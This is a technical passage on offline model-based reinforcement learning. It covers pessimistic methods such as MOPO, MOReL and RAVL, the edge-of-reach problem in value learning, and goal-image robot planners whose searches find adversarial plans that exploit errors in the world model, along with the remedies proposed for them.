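In the original MOPO, each network in the ensemble predicts a bell curve, and u is the spread of the widest one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* instead describes u as typically ensemble disagreement. Using the spread is odd because, as Chua and colleagues had warned, it is arbitrary far from the training data. Yet when Yu and colleagues tried disagreement instead, it did about equally well on two standard tasks and worse on two that required new behaviour.

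### Ending the rollout

MOReL uses a threshold instead of a gradual penalty. Kidambi and colleagues trained four networks and measured the largest distance between any two networks' predictions. If this distance exceeds the threshold, the imagined robot moves to an extra state called HALT, which it can never leave and where it receives a low reward at every step.

Suppose plan A crosses the threshold on its fourth step and HALT costs 1 per step. Plan A then scores 4 − 6 = −2, and plan B wins with 7. With a slightly higher threshold, plan A would keep its full score of 10. Yu and colleagues point out that a gradual penalty lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states, which MOReL's threshold prevents.

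Kidambi and colleagues varied the threshold on Hopper, expressing it as a multiple of the largest disagreement in the recordings. In this test, crossing the threshold ended the episode without a further penalty.

| Threshold | Return in the pessimistic model | Real return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,315 | 2,082 |
| 0.2 | 2,480 | 3,244 |
| 0.5 | 3,075 | 3,360 |
| 1 | 3,543 | 3,596 |
| 5 | 3,246 | 3,028 |
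| None | 3,656 | 2,810 |

The strictest threshold removed the overestimate but also much of the performance. Kidambi and colleagues attribute part of this loss to abrupt endings during training, which make the policy harder to optimise. The threshold at which the model's score was nearly right gave the best result.

### What the guarantee requires

Both methods come with a proof that depends on a strong assumption. In MOPO's version, u(s, a) must be at least as large as the model's error for every state and action. Let η(π) be the true return of a policy π, and let ε(π) be the uncertainty it is expected to accumulate in imagined rollouts, discounted in the same way as reward. For a suitable λ, the predicted return is then within λε(π) of η(π). Subtracting the penalty λε(π) gives a score that is never above the true return and never more than 2λε(π) below it. The planner picks the policy π̂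 with the highest penalised score, so for every policy π,

η(π̂) ≥ η(π) − 2λε(π).

This means the chosen policy is nearly as good as any policy that stays where the model is reliable. If the assumption holds with λ = 1 in the example, plan A's true return is between 5 and 15 and plan B's is between 6 and 8, so choosing B guarantees a return of at least 6.

As with the simulation lemma, a wider search cannot weaken this bound. But the simulation lemma depends on the model's single worst prediction, while this bound depends only on the uncertainty along the comparison policy's path. The gridworld model that turned rocks into diamonds at the north wall had the worst possible error there. If u were large at that wall, the error would not harm an agent whose best policy never pushes a rock against it.

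*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) distinguishes single-policy coverage, where the data need to cover only one good policy, from all-policy coverage. Pessimism is valuable because it can work with only single-policy coverage. Theorists express coverage as a coefficient, usually the largest ratio between how often the good policy visits a situation and how often the data contain it. If a good driver spends 10% of the time on motorways and the recordings only 0.1%, the coefficient is at least 100. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025), the amount of data needed grows with this coefficient, and if the coefficient is infinite, reliable improvement is impossible without further assumptions.

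MOReL's bound measures the data's coverage by T, the number of steps the best policy takes before it enters unknown territory. With unlimited data and a perfect search, MOReL's policy falls short of the best one by at most 2R/(1−γ) times the expected value of γ^T, where R is the largest reward. For R = 1 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 73 if T is 100 and 1.3 if T is 500. Kidambi and colleagues also proved that in the worst case no offline method can do much better, because the recordings don't contain the information it would need.

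Neither method's practical u satisfies the assumption, as both papers acknowledge. The theoretical λ is also very large. If u measures misplaced probability and rewards are at most 1, λ is γ/(1−γ), or 99 for γ = 0.99, because a single wrong transition could lose the agent all its future reward. Yu and colleagues tuned λ instead, using values from 0.5 to 5 on the standard tasks, though their u had different units.

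### The first results

The standard test was D4RL, a collection of recordings from simulated robots, with scores scaled so that 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. MOPO beat MBPO, which has no penalty, on 11 of 12 datasets. It did poorly on recordings from a single half-trained policy, which vary little. On such recordings of a two-legged walker, MOPO scored 17.8 and the best model-free method scored 81.3.

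The exception among the 12 was a Hopper dataset that included expert play, where MOPO scored 23.7, MBPO 56.0 and plain imitation of the recordings 111.9. The guarantee implies that the policy should do about as well as whatever produced the recordings, since the model is most reliable on the recorded behaviour. So either u was not a valid bound on the model's error in this case, or training failed to find the best penalised policy.

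MOPO's more interesting success was on tasks that the recordings did not show. Yu and colleagues took recordings of Ant, a four-legged robot, learning to run straight ahead, and changed the reward so that the robot had to run at a 30-degree angle. MOPO's average return was 2,531, above the best recorded episode (2,312), while MBPO's was 14. At 45 degrees MOPO fell below the best recorded episode, and at 60 and 90 degrees it failed. In a simulator of HIV treatment, MOPO scored 13,485, below both the best recorded episode (15,986) and an agent allowed to experiment (25,716).

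MOReL scored highest on 12 of the 20 datasets in its main comparison, while the next best method scored highest on 5. On the D4RL benchmark, MOReL averaged 64.4 and MOPO averaged 36.6. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) later combined MOPO's penalty with the learning algorithm PPO for use on real robots.

### Other ways to be pessimistic

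Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, argued that neural networks estimate their own uncertainty too unreliably to build on. COMBO has no u. While the critic learns from real and imagined transitions, its training objective also includes

β × (average value of imagined state-action pairs − average value of recorded ones).

Minimising this term lowers the values of state-action pairs from the model's rollouts and raises the values of recorded pairs. Suppose the critic stores each value separately and draws half of its training data from each source. After one update, the value of a pair that occurs only in the rollouts is 2β below its ordinary target, while the value of a pair equally common in both sources is at its ordinary target. The correction therefore depends on how common a pair is in the rollouts relative to the recordings, regardless of how well the model predicts it. COMBO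 had the highest score on 9 of 12 D4RL datasets.

*RAMBO-RL* (2022) changes the model itself, training the transition model both to fit the recordings and to lower the value of the current policy. Where the recordings clearly show what happens next, the model can't lower that value much without fitting them worse. Elsewhere, its predictions shift towards bad outcomes, so a policy that relied on an overly favourable prediction loses its advantage.

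MOBILE (Sun et al., 2023) still uses an ensemble but measures disagreement in the value updates instead of the predicted states. Suppose two networks' predictions of a robot's foot position differ by ten centimetres on flat ground. Both positions have the same value, so there is no penalty. If the predictions differ by one centimetre at the edge of a cliff, and the critic values one at 50 and the other at 0, the penalty is large. This penalises errors that affect decisions, but it relies on the critic having learned to assign a low value to going over the edge. *VIPO* (2025) uses a related measure, the inconsistency of value estimates, when training the model.

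The newest of these designs, from Fang, Zhang and colleagues' *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), replaces the bell curve with a network that gives every possible next state an energy E, with probability proportional to e^(−E). If a robot's foot may either catch on a step or clear it, a network trained to minimise its average error will predict something in between that never happens. The energy network can give low energy to both real outcomes and high energy to the impossible one between them. Training contrasts each recorded next state with similar but false ones, made by slightly altering a compressed version of the real one.

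The method uses the same energy to decide when to end a rollout. If even the most plausible next state has an energy above a threshold, the rollout ends, as in MOReL. Otherwise, the method penalises disagreement about value, much as MOBILE does.

Fang and colleagues report these D4RL averages:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| COMBO | 66.8 |
| RAMBO | 67.7 |
| MOPO | 70.3 |
| MOBILE | 80.0 |
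| Fang and colleagues' method | 80.8 |

The last two scores are too close to rank. MOPO's average here is nearly twice the average the MOReL paper gives for it, although both tables present the figure as a published result, so scores from different papers may not be comparable. A more informative result is the 35.3 that Fang and colleagues got when they reran an earlier energy-based method that penalised only disagreement about states. They conclude that a model with lower prediction error still needs a good penalty.

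### Choosing λ without a trial

A policy's score in the pessimistic model can't be used to choose λ, because it is highest when there is no penalty. Yu, Thomas and colleagues instead tried several combinations of λ and rollout length on each dataset and reported the one with the best final performance in the simulator, which served as the real environment. Kidambi and colleagues also chose their settings by running policies in the simulator. Ha and Schmidhuber had the same difficulty with temperature, but it is worse here because offline methods are meant for cases where such trials are unacceptable. The best value also varies with the data. For an offline version of DreamerV2, *Challenges and Opportunities in Offline Reinforcement Learning from Visual Observations* (2022) used λ = 10 for most datasets but 3 for recordings of random behaviour.

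Importance sampling would avoid the trials by estimating each candidate's return from the recordings, giving extra weight to episodes that the new policy would probably have produced. Jiang and Xie explain why it becomes unreliable over long episodes. Suppose the recorded agent chose between two actions at random, and the new policy always takes the first. Only about one 20-step episode in a million (2²⁰) will match the new policy throughout.

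Yu, Kumar and colleagues object to tuning with real trials, so they give COMBO a rule for choosing its settings offline. They train with several settings and keep the one that gives imagined data the lowest estimated values relative to recorded data. This guards against overestimation but could favour a setting that is too cautious.

### How good are the uncertainty estimates?

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether the penalties are large where the model is wrong. They first applied each model to data collected by other policies. For a harder test, they trained policies in the model with no penalty, picked the five whose returns the model overestimated most, and replayed their imagined states and actions in the MuJoCo simulator to get the true next states. The table gives the rank correlation between penalty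 and true error, where 1 is perfect.

| Penalty | Half Cheetah, other recordings | Half Cheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other recordings | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widest bell curve (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest disagreement (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation of the whole ensemble | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Variance of log-likelihood | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

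The standard deviation in the third row combines the width of the bell curves with the disagreement between them. Offline methods had rarely used this textbook measure, but it did slightly better than MOPO's and MOReL's own. On Half Cheetah, every penalty was less accurate for policies that exploited the model, which is the behaviour the penalties are meant to prevent. A correlation of 0.6 is useful for training but falls far short of the guarantee's requirement that u exceed the error everywhere.

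Lu and colleagues also found that longer rollouts usually helped when combined with larger penalties. With a single setting for all environments, they scored 43% higher than an earlier method tuned by grid search, so λ may not always need separate tuning for each task. They found that good penalties can be low even for states far from the recordings, if the model predicts those states correctly. This lets a method like MOPO train a robot to run at a 30-degree angle from recordings of a robot learning to run straight.

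However, where the model is uncertain, a penalty discourages good actions as strongly as bad ones. If a doctor's records contain few cases of an effective drug at a high dose, a pessimistic policy will avoid that dose whether it cures patients or harms them. Ni and colleagues take a Bayesian approach without an explicit penalty. Several penalised methods fail even when given a perfect model, so their results must depend on more than the penalty.

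### Repairing the model instead

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes correcting the model's errors without new trials. A person compares two imagined transitions and picks the more physically realistic one. Most people can see that a robot shouldn't pass through a wall, even if they couldn't steer it through a maze.

The wording of the question can change which imagined route a person picks. If one route reaches the goal in three steps by passing through a wall and another takes seven steps around it, a person asked which is better may pick the first. A reward model trained on that answer would reinforce the exploit. The same person would probably pick the second if asked which is more realistic.

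The answers train the transition model directly. The method sets the probability that a person prefers transition 0 to transition 1 at

1/(1 + e^(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀)),

where ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the two transitions. Suppose it gives 0.6 to passing through the wall and 0.2 to stopping in front of it. It then implies a 25% chance that the person finds stopping more realistic. When the person does choose stopping, training raises the probability of stopping relative to passing through.

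One such answer carries far less information than a recorded transition. In small puzzle games, a model trained from scratch needed about a million answers to match or beat one trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. RENEW therefore starts from a trained model and uses most of its questions on states where an ensemble's predictions differ. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 answers raised the share of transitions predicted correctly from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the questions were spread evenly. In the box-pushing game Sokoban, evenly spread questions made the trained model worse, while RENEW improved it.

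In these experiments, a program that knew the true transitions gave the answers instead of people, so the answers had none of the mistakes and disagreements of human judges. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured mainly prediction error and uncertainty, and did not report whether policies trained in the repaired models did better in the real mazes. At 97.2% accuracy, one transition in 36 is still wrong, and a planner may be able to exploit even a single false gap in a wall. RENEW also depends on the same signal as the penalties, so it will rarely query a false gap if every network in the ensemble is confident that the gap exists.

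## What happens when the learned model is replaced by the true one

MOPO, MOReL and RENEW all treat errors in the learned model as the reason offline policies fail. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics and leaving the training procedure unchanged. Performance collapsed on most benchmark tasks, when it should have improved because a policy can't exploit errors in a model that has none.

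When the true dynamics replace the learned model, there is no model uncertainty to penalise, so methods such as MOPO and MOBILE become the same algorithm. It trains a policy and a value function on short rollouts from recorded states. The table gives D4RL scores for MOBILE with its learned model, then with the true dynamics.

| Robot | Recordings of a half-trained policy | Recordings of an agent's training | Recordings of half-trained and expert policies |
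|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 74.6 → 72.2 | 71.7 → 72.2 | 108.2 → 84.9 |
| Hopper | 106.6 → 17.2 | 103.9 → 71.5 | 112.6 → 6.1 |
| Walker2d | 87.7 → 7.2 | 89.9 → 7.9 | 115.2 → 7.7 |

Five of the nine scores fell by 84% or more. Hamrick and colleagues had seen something similar in MuZero, where a breadth-first search failed even with a perfect simulator because the value estimates were wrong.

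### States reached one step too late

Imagine a corridor of numbered cells in which the agent moves one cell per step. The recordings cover cells 1 to 3, and every imagined rollout starts in one of these cells and lasts two steps. One rollout goes

3 → 4 → 5.

This gives the program two training examples, one leaving cell 3 and one leaving cell 4. For each, it updates the value of the state and action the agent started with:

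Q(s, a) ← r + γQ(s′, π(s′)).

The value of cell 5 therefore helps set the value of cell 4. But no rollout reaches cell 5 with a step remaining, so no example starts there, and the program never corrects cell 5's value, even with more rollouts. Cell 4 doesn't have this problem, because the agent can reach it after one step and then try actions from it.

Sims and colleagues call a state like cell 5 edge-of-reach. In rollouts of k steps, some policy can reach such a state at step k, but no policy can reach it at any step from 1 to k − 1. If the state's estimated value is wrong by ε, the updates pass an error of γ^(k−t)ε back to the state at step t.

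Maximisation then turns errors in both directions into overestimates, as in the optimizer's curse. The policy moves towards edge states whose values are too high and away from those whose values are too low. The overestimates can also compound, because one network stores all the values, and raising the value of cell 4 tends to raise that of cell 5. Suppose all rewards are zero and the network's value for cell 5 is always 5% higher than for cell 4. Each update then multiplies the value of cell 4 by 0.99 × 1.05, or about 1.04. After 100 updates it is about 48 times its starting value, and after 500 it is about 260 million times.

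Offline methods without a world model have long had the same problem with actions, because they use values for actions that the recordings don't contain and nothing corrects those values. A world model was meant to solve this by letting the agent simulate any action, but cutting the rollouts short causes the same problem for states. The problem is probably less severe for an agent that keeps collecting data, as in MBPO's original setting, than for one limited to fixed recordings, because the states it visits become new starting points for rollouts.

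### Ruling out exploited rewards

The collapse under the true dynamics shows that this fault can ruin a policy without any model error, but not that it caused the collapse with a learned model. To investigate that, Sims and colleagues compared the value estimates with the rewards. With a learned model and no penalty, the value estimates grew beyond 10¹⁰. At γ = 0.99 the effective horizon is 100 steps, so imagined rewards of about 10⁸ per step would have been needed to produce such values. The sampled rewards stayed below 10. On Walker2d they averaged 3.96 both in the model and under the true dynamics, and on the other two robots the model's rewards were slightly lower than the true ones.

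This is strong evidence about the explosion, since rewards below 10 can't add up to a discounted return above 1,000, whatever states the model predicts. It doesn't rule out exploitation on a smaller scale. Kidambi and colleagues' unprotected Hopper policy had a predicted return 30% above its real one, and model errors could easily produce a gap of that size.

Sims and colleagues also reproduced the failure in a toy environment with an exact model. A point moves on a plane, and each action is added to its position. Rollouts start inside a 4-by-4 square and last 10 steps, although a full episode lasts 30. Performance rose for the first 25 rounds of training, then the policy began to move toward places it had never sampled. After about 160 rounds it was reaching edge states, and performance collapsed. The final policy moved toward an arbitrary edge state regardless of the reward.

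When the training was repeated with the correct values supplied at edge states, which made up only 0.4% of the states sampled, the policy learned the task. This method is impossible in practice because it requires knowing the correct values in advance, but it isolates the cause more cleanly than the benchmark runs do.

### Pessimism about values

Sims and colleagues' remedy, Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL), trains an ensemble of value networks, usually ten. Each network learns from the lowest estimate in the ensemble:

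Q_n(s, a) ← r + γ min_i Q_i(s′, π(s′)).

At states where training often corrects the values, the networks give similar estimates, so taking the minimum changes little. At edge states their estimates spread out, so the minimum is low. If ten networks put a familiar state between 50 and 52 and an edge state between 20 and 90, the updates use 50 and 20, and the policy no longer gains by heading for the edge. MOPO's penalty vanishes as the world model improves, but the penalty from taking the minimum doesn't depend on the world model's uncertainty.

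With the true dynamics, RAVL scored between 76 and 109 on all nine datasets in the table. With learned models, it averaged 77.3 on 12 datasets without any penalty for model uncertainty, close to MOBILE's 80.0. This suggests that model errors do little harm in short rollouts on these tasks.

Sims and colleagues conclude that the older penalties worked largely by accident, because uncertainty about the dynamics tends to be higher far from the recordings, where edge states also tend to lie. The correlation between MOPO's penalty and the spread of RAVL's value networks was modest, from 0.27 to 0.49 on three datasets, so neither penalty is a close substitute for the other.

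The evidence from camera images is more mixed. When Sims and colleagues added RAVL to an offline version of DreamerV2, the average score rose from 35.5 to 37.6, a small gain given the large variation between runs. They also kept the usual penalty for model uncertainty in these experiments, because removing it made the results worse.

### Training for many possible worlds

Ni and colleagues drop explicit pessimism altogether. Their method, NEUBAY (for "neutral Bayesian"), treats an ensemble of 100 world models as a sample of the worlds that fit the recordings. A cautious method looks for the policy whose return is highest in the worst plausible world. NEUBAY instead maximises the average return over all of them:

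max_π E_m[J(π, m)],

where J(π, m) is the return of policy π in world m. Each imagined rollout stays in one world from start to finish. The policy has a memory of the whole episode, so it can work out from what has happened which kind of world it is in, and change its behaviour accordingly.

Ni and colleagues illustrate the idea with a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two arms. The recordings contain 1,000 pulls of the first arm, which has a 50% chance of paying 1, and none of the second. The models' predictions vary little for the first arm and about ten times as much for the second. With a heavy enough penalty, the agent pulls the first arm forever. The Bayesian agent tries the second arm for a while and then settles on whichever seems better.

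Suppose an agent has 100 pulls, spends ten of them on the second arm and then pulls the better arm for the rest. If the second arm gives a reward 1% of the time, the agent collects about 45 rewards on average, 5 fewer than the 50 it would get from the first arm alone. If the second arm gives a reward 99% of the time, the agent averages 99, a gain of 49.

The calculation is less attractive when a failed trial injures a patient, and Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical. The sampled worlds also have a weakness. The recordings contain no data on the second arm, so the spread of the models' predictions for it depends on how the networks were initialised and how they extrapolate. If all the models happened to predict a low payoff, the agent would have no reason to try that arm.

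### Why longer rollouts helped

In place of a penalty, NEUBAY relies on long rollouts to keep overestimated values under control. Ni and colleagues extend Sims and colleagues' analysis to show that the error in the value at the start of an H-step rollout is at most

δ_H + γδ_{H−1} + … + γ^(H−1)δ_1 + γ^H ε,

where ε is the error at the uncorrected final state and each δ_j is the error left by one update, with δ_H belonging to the first step of the rollout. If the final value is too high by 1,000 and γ is 0.99, it can add 904 to the starting value after 10 steps but only 6 after 512.

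This bound applies to values in the imagined world, so it doesn't account for the model's errors. To limit these errors, NEUBAY ends a rollout when the models' disagreement exceeds the highest level in the recordings. With this rule, the 75th-percentile rollout length was 64 to 512 steps in most tasks with 1,000-step episodes.

A stricter threshold should have made training safer if model error were the main danger. When Ni and colleagues lowered it to the 90th percentile of disagreement in the recordings, most rollouts lasted 10 steps or fewer, and the average score on 12 D4RL locomotion datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5. The estimated values were far above what the policies actually achieved. They also tried fixed lengths, with these results on three of the datasets:

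| Dataset | 3 steps | 10 steps | 256 steps | Cut by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah, half-trained policy | 41.9 | 66.9 | 75.8 | 78.6 |
| Hopper, half-trained and expert | 1.7 | 3.2 | 115.8 | 114.8 |
| Walker2d, half-trained policy | 2.4 | 4.5 | 60.2 | 106.4 |

Short rollouts failed badly on Hopper and Walker2d. But on Walker2d, the fixed 256-step rollouts also did much worse than the ones NEUBAY cut short when the models' predictions disagreed, as one would expect if model errors were harming the long rollouts.

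Rollouts this long were usable partly because Ni and colleagues added layer normalisation to the models. It rescales the numbers inside a network to a standard size, which limits how far one prediction can move the state. The possible movement therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps instead of exponentially. Without layer normalisation, the prediction errors exploded in 16 of 18 tests.

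Memory mattered less for locomotion than the bandit example suggests. A version of NEUBAY that was given only the current state averaged 75.8 on the D4RL locomotion datasets. On NeoRL, a similar benchmark with narrower recordings, it scored slightly higher than the full version (66.8 against 64.7). NEUBAY's locomotion results are therefore better evidence that long rollouts help than that adapting to an unknown world does. In AntMaze, however, the version without memory failed almost completely.

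### Where pessimism still won

Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets. It had the highest average score yet reported on seven of them, and three of those gains were statistically significant. Pessimistic methods had the best average in all four groups of tasks:

| Tasks | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic world-model method |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion (9) | 64.7 | 73.3 |
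| Adroit, a simulated hand (6) | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze (6) | 28.8 | 64.9 |

How well NEUBAY did compared with other methods depended on the recorded behaviour. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets of poor behaviour and on 5 of 7 datasets of moderately good and fairly varied behaviour. It was among the best on only 3 of 15 datasets of moderately good but narrow behaviour. That fits the bandit example, in which trying something new helps when the recorded behaviour leaves a lot of room for improvement.

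Putting a penalty back into NEUBAY raised its score on one Hopper dataset from 54.2 to 105.8. In AntMaze, even a small penalty cut NEUBAY's average score from 43.2 to 5.0 on the four mazes where it had any success. The best penalty strength, λ, varied between datasets, so adding the penalty brings back the difficulty of choosing λ. Ni and colleagues tuned two other NEUBAY settings for each dataset using trials in the real environment, and the competing methods were tuned the same way.

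### The errors that remain

Sims and colleagues describe model error as a separate problem, and recommend combining RAVL with an uncertainty penalty where that error is serious. The problem was small in their benchmarks because their models were very accurate over a few steps, but it grows with longer rollouts. In *ADM-v2*, Lin, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran imagined rollouts for whole episodes, up to 1,000 steps, and found that policies trained in other kinds of learned model got worse as errors accumulated. Their own model predicts several steps ahead directly from one state and a list of actions, so it feeds its predictions back in less often. It achieved state-of-the-art results on D4RL and NeoRL, but it also used an uncertainty penalty.

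Chung, Lee and Oh (*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models*, 2026) try to reduce both problems. Their model directly predicts a state n steps ahead under the current policy, and they cap n because distant states are hard to predict. The method's average success rate on 100 tasks was 14% higher than the strongest competitor's. The model still learns to make long-range predictions from its own shorter-range ones, so errors can build up during training even without step-by-step rollouts.

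Part of what researchers had called model exploitation in offline benchmarks was therefore a fault in value learning, which a better world model would not have fixed. A planner without a learned value function can't have this fault. Ha and Schmidhuber trained their Doom controller without a value function, yet at the model's ordinary sampling temperature it still survived longer in the model than in the real game.

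## Robot planners that search for actions leading to a goal image

With many robot planners, the user supplies a picture of the desired result, such as a block in its final position, and the planner searches for actions whose predicted outcome matches the picture. These planners have neither a reward head nor a learned value function, so if a plan ends further from the goal than predicted, the world model's predictions must be wrong. This makes exploitation easier to isolate than in an agent like Dreamer.

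### From a picture to a search

An encoder E turns the current camera image and the goal image into latent states, and a predictor f estimates how each action changes the latent state. Like MuZero, these models do not reconstruct images, but they differ from it in learning by comparing each predicted latent state with the one the encoder produces from the next real image. DINO-WM uses DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, as its encoder and keeps it frozen while the predictor learns, whereas LeWM trains its encoder and predictor together. Trained versions of DINO-WM and LeWM are public, as are those of a similar family, JEPA-WM, so researchers can test different planners on the same model.

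To score a plan of H actions, the planner encodes the current image as ẑ₀, applies ẑ_{t+1} = f(ẑ_t, a_t) at each step, and computes the cost

C(a) = ‖ẑ_H − E(goal image)‖²,

the squared distance between the predicted final state and the goal. CEM needs only this number. A gradient-based planner also calculates how the cost would change with each action, and repeatedly updates the whole plan:

a ← a − η∇C(a),

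where η sets the size of the update. Suppose the latent state is a single number, each action adds its own value to it, and the goal is 10 away. If all five actions start at zero, the gradient for each is 2 × (0 − 10) = −20. With η = 0.1, one update sets every action to 2, and the predicted state reaches the goal. A neural network's predictions are less regular, so a real planner may take 100 such steps.

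The same calculation can fool an image classifier. If a program holds the classifier fixed and changes an image's pixels to raise the probability of "cat", the result may look nothing like a cat. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* shows a mosaic of coloured blocks that a classifier labels a tabby cat with probability 0.99. Researchers call such an image an adversarial example. In planning, the actions replace the pixels and the goal replaces the class. A plan is adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails when the robot executes it.

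### A reactor and a running robot

Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) had already called planning "an adversarial attack against the agent's own forward model" in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*. Their planner worked with measured quantities instead of images. In one example, it had to raise production in a simulated chemical reactor from 100 to 130 kilomoles per hour by adjusting three valves, which controlled two feeds and an outlet. They trained a model on recordings of a conventional controller and optimised the valve settings with a gradient-based method. The resulting plan changed the settings abruptly, and when they applied it, the reactor departed from the predicted path and exceeded its pressure limit.

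To fix this, they penalised unfamiliar plans. They trained a second network, g, to remove noise from short stretches of recorded states and actions. Such a network returns familiar stretches almost unchanged but alters unfamiliar ones. So for each stretch x in a plan, the planner subtracts α‖g(x) − x‖² from the plan's score, where α sets the strength of the penalty.

Boney and colleagues tested the penalty on Half Cheetah, the two-legged running robot, using ensembles trained with PETS. It raised CEM's average return from 10,955 to 12,967. Gradient search failed completely without the penalty and scored 12,796 with it. On the cart with a pole, where the model was already accurate, the penalty made no noticeable difference. They argue that a more efficient optimiser is more likely to exploit the model's errors. This may explain why planners had rarely used gradients, even though gradients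 work so well for training neural networks.

### Smoothing the model

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in DINO-WM by subtracting each plan's predicted cost from the cost of the state it reached in the simulator. In the navigation task PointMaze, gradient search lowered the predicted cost but not the real one, so the gap grew as the search went on. CEM lowered both, with almost no gap.

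They considered two explanations and tried a remedy for each. Gradient search may move into states unlike the training data, where the model's predictions are wrong, or the cost may vary so unevenly with the actions that the search gets stuck in local minima.

Online world modelling addresses the lack of data. The program makes a plan by gradient search, executes it in the simulator, and trains the model on what really happened. Adversarial world modelling addresses the uneven cost, and needs only the original recordings. For each recorded transition from z to z′ under action a, it looks for small changes δ to the state and action that make the prediction worst, then trains the model to reduce the error

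‖f(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z′‖².

The target z′ stays the same even though a slightly different action would lead to a slightly different state. Training therefore makes the model's predictions less sensitive to small changes, including some that matter. In tests on a task called Wall, large changes to the latent state made planning much worse.

The table gives success rates over 50 problems per task, with replanning after each step.

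| Task | Gradient, original model | Gradient, retrained on executed plans | Gradient, adversarial training | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reacher, a two-joint arm | 42% | – | 76% | 66% |

After adversarial training, gradient search matched or beat CEM on these tasks in about a tenth of the time, though its lead on PointMaze was only three problems out of 50. Adversarial training also narrowed the gap between real and predicted cost and reduced the number of false low points in the cost.

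Retraining on executed plans did neither, and Agrawal and colleagues conclude that more data alone will not make gradient search reliable. But on PointMaze, where they measured the gap, this retraining raised success by 20 percentage points, so success with replanning seems to depend on more than the gap in a single plan.

### CEM plans that succeed and then fail

CEM doesn't always avoid exploiting model errors. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* ran CEM once per problem, without replanning, and executed its current plan after every round of the search. On Wall, where an agent has to pass through a door into another room, success with DINO-WM peaked at 56% after 11 rounds. It fell to 39% after the usual 30 rounds and 28% after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling throughout the search.

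For 122 of the 148 problems, at least one of the 30 plans worked, but the final plan failed on 64 of those 122. This share, 52%, is the adversarial rate. It somewhat overstates the harm, because it compares one plan with the best of 30, and some of the early successes were probably lucky. But in all 61 of these failures where the researchers could compare the final plan with the one that worked, the final plan had the lower predicted cost, so the search had discarded a working plan for one that the model overrated.

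Some of these plans used larger actions than any in the training data. Limiting every action to the recorded range cut the adversarial rate on Wall from 52% to 37%. In Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a cube, only 3% of the actions were out of range, and the rate stayed at 16% with the limit. Most of the adversarial plans there combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model predicted wrongly.

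The predicted cost barely distinguished failing plans from successful ones, with an AUC of 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube (random guessing gives 0.5). The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example did slightly worse than chance, and the best of several other novelty scores reached 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on Cube. The search had found plans that the model predicted would end at the goal, and a state at the goal resembles the training data whether or not the robot can reach it by following the plan.

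### Why CEM had looked safe

Part of the disagreement comes from the task. Agrawal and colleagues measured the gap in PointMaze, where the later experiment also found nothing wrong with CEM. It solved all 50 problems there and lost none. CEM also lost none on PushT with DINO-WM. The later experiment found the trouble on Wall, where Agrawal and colleagues reported only success with replanning.

Replanning can hide how often single plans fail. On Wall, CEM succeeded 39% of the time with a single plan from a full 30-round search. The released test procedure stops each search after 10 rounds and lets the agent plan again. With that procedure, CEM's success rate was 88% after the second plan. Agrawal and colleagues ran all 30 rounds but replanned up to 10 times, and CEM reached 82%.

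Replanning can also make exploitation worse. Boney and colleagues' planner started each new search from the previous solution, so the optimiser in effect spent more steps on every action and had more chances to exploit errors in the model.

The measures differ too. An average gap between costs may hardly change if the planner fails on a few problems it had solved before. This happened in TwoRoom, another task with a door, where CEM failed on 7% of the problems it had solved.

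### Reading the actions back

A predicted path can look realistic and still not match the actions that supposedly produced it. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* addresses this with a round-trip check. A small network learns from recordings to estimate which action leads from one latent state to the next. During planning, the network estimates the action linking two consecutive predicted states, and the planner penalises any difference between that estimate and the planned action. ACID, an earlier method from 2026, introduced this kind of penalty.

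The complication is that these world models predict one state for every block of five actions. If only the sum of the actions affects where the agent ends up, the blocks (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and (5, 0, 0, 0, 0) lead to the same state. A network that has to estimate the individual actions can do no better than their average. It would give the second block a squared error of 16 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 20, even if the world model had predicted its outcome perfectly. The round-trip check therefore estimates only the sum. Its penalty is the average over all blocks of

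‖g(ẑ_t, ẑ_{t+1}) − s(a_t)‖²,

where s(a_t) is the sum of the planned actions and g is the network's estimate. If a block's actions add up to 8 but the two predicted states look like ones that a total of 5 would connect, the block's penalty is 9. The planner adds a weighted version of the average to the predicted cost. The check doesn't have to identify every adversarial plan. It only has to raise the cost of such a plan, relative to a working one, by more than the model's mistaken preference for it.

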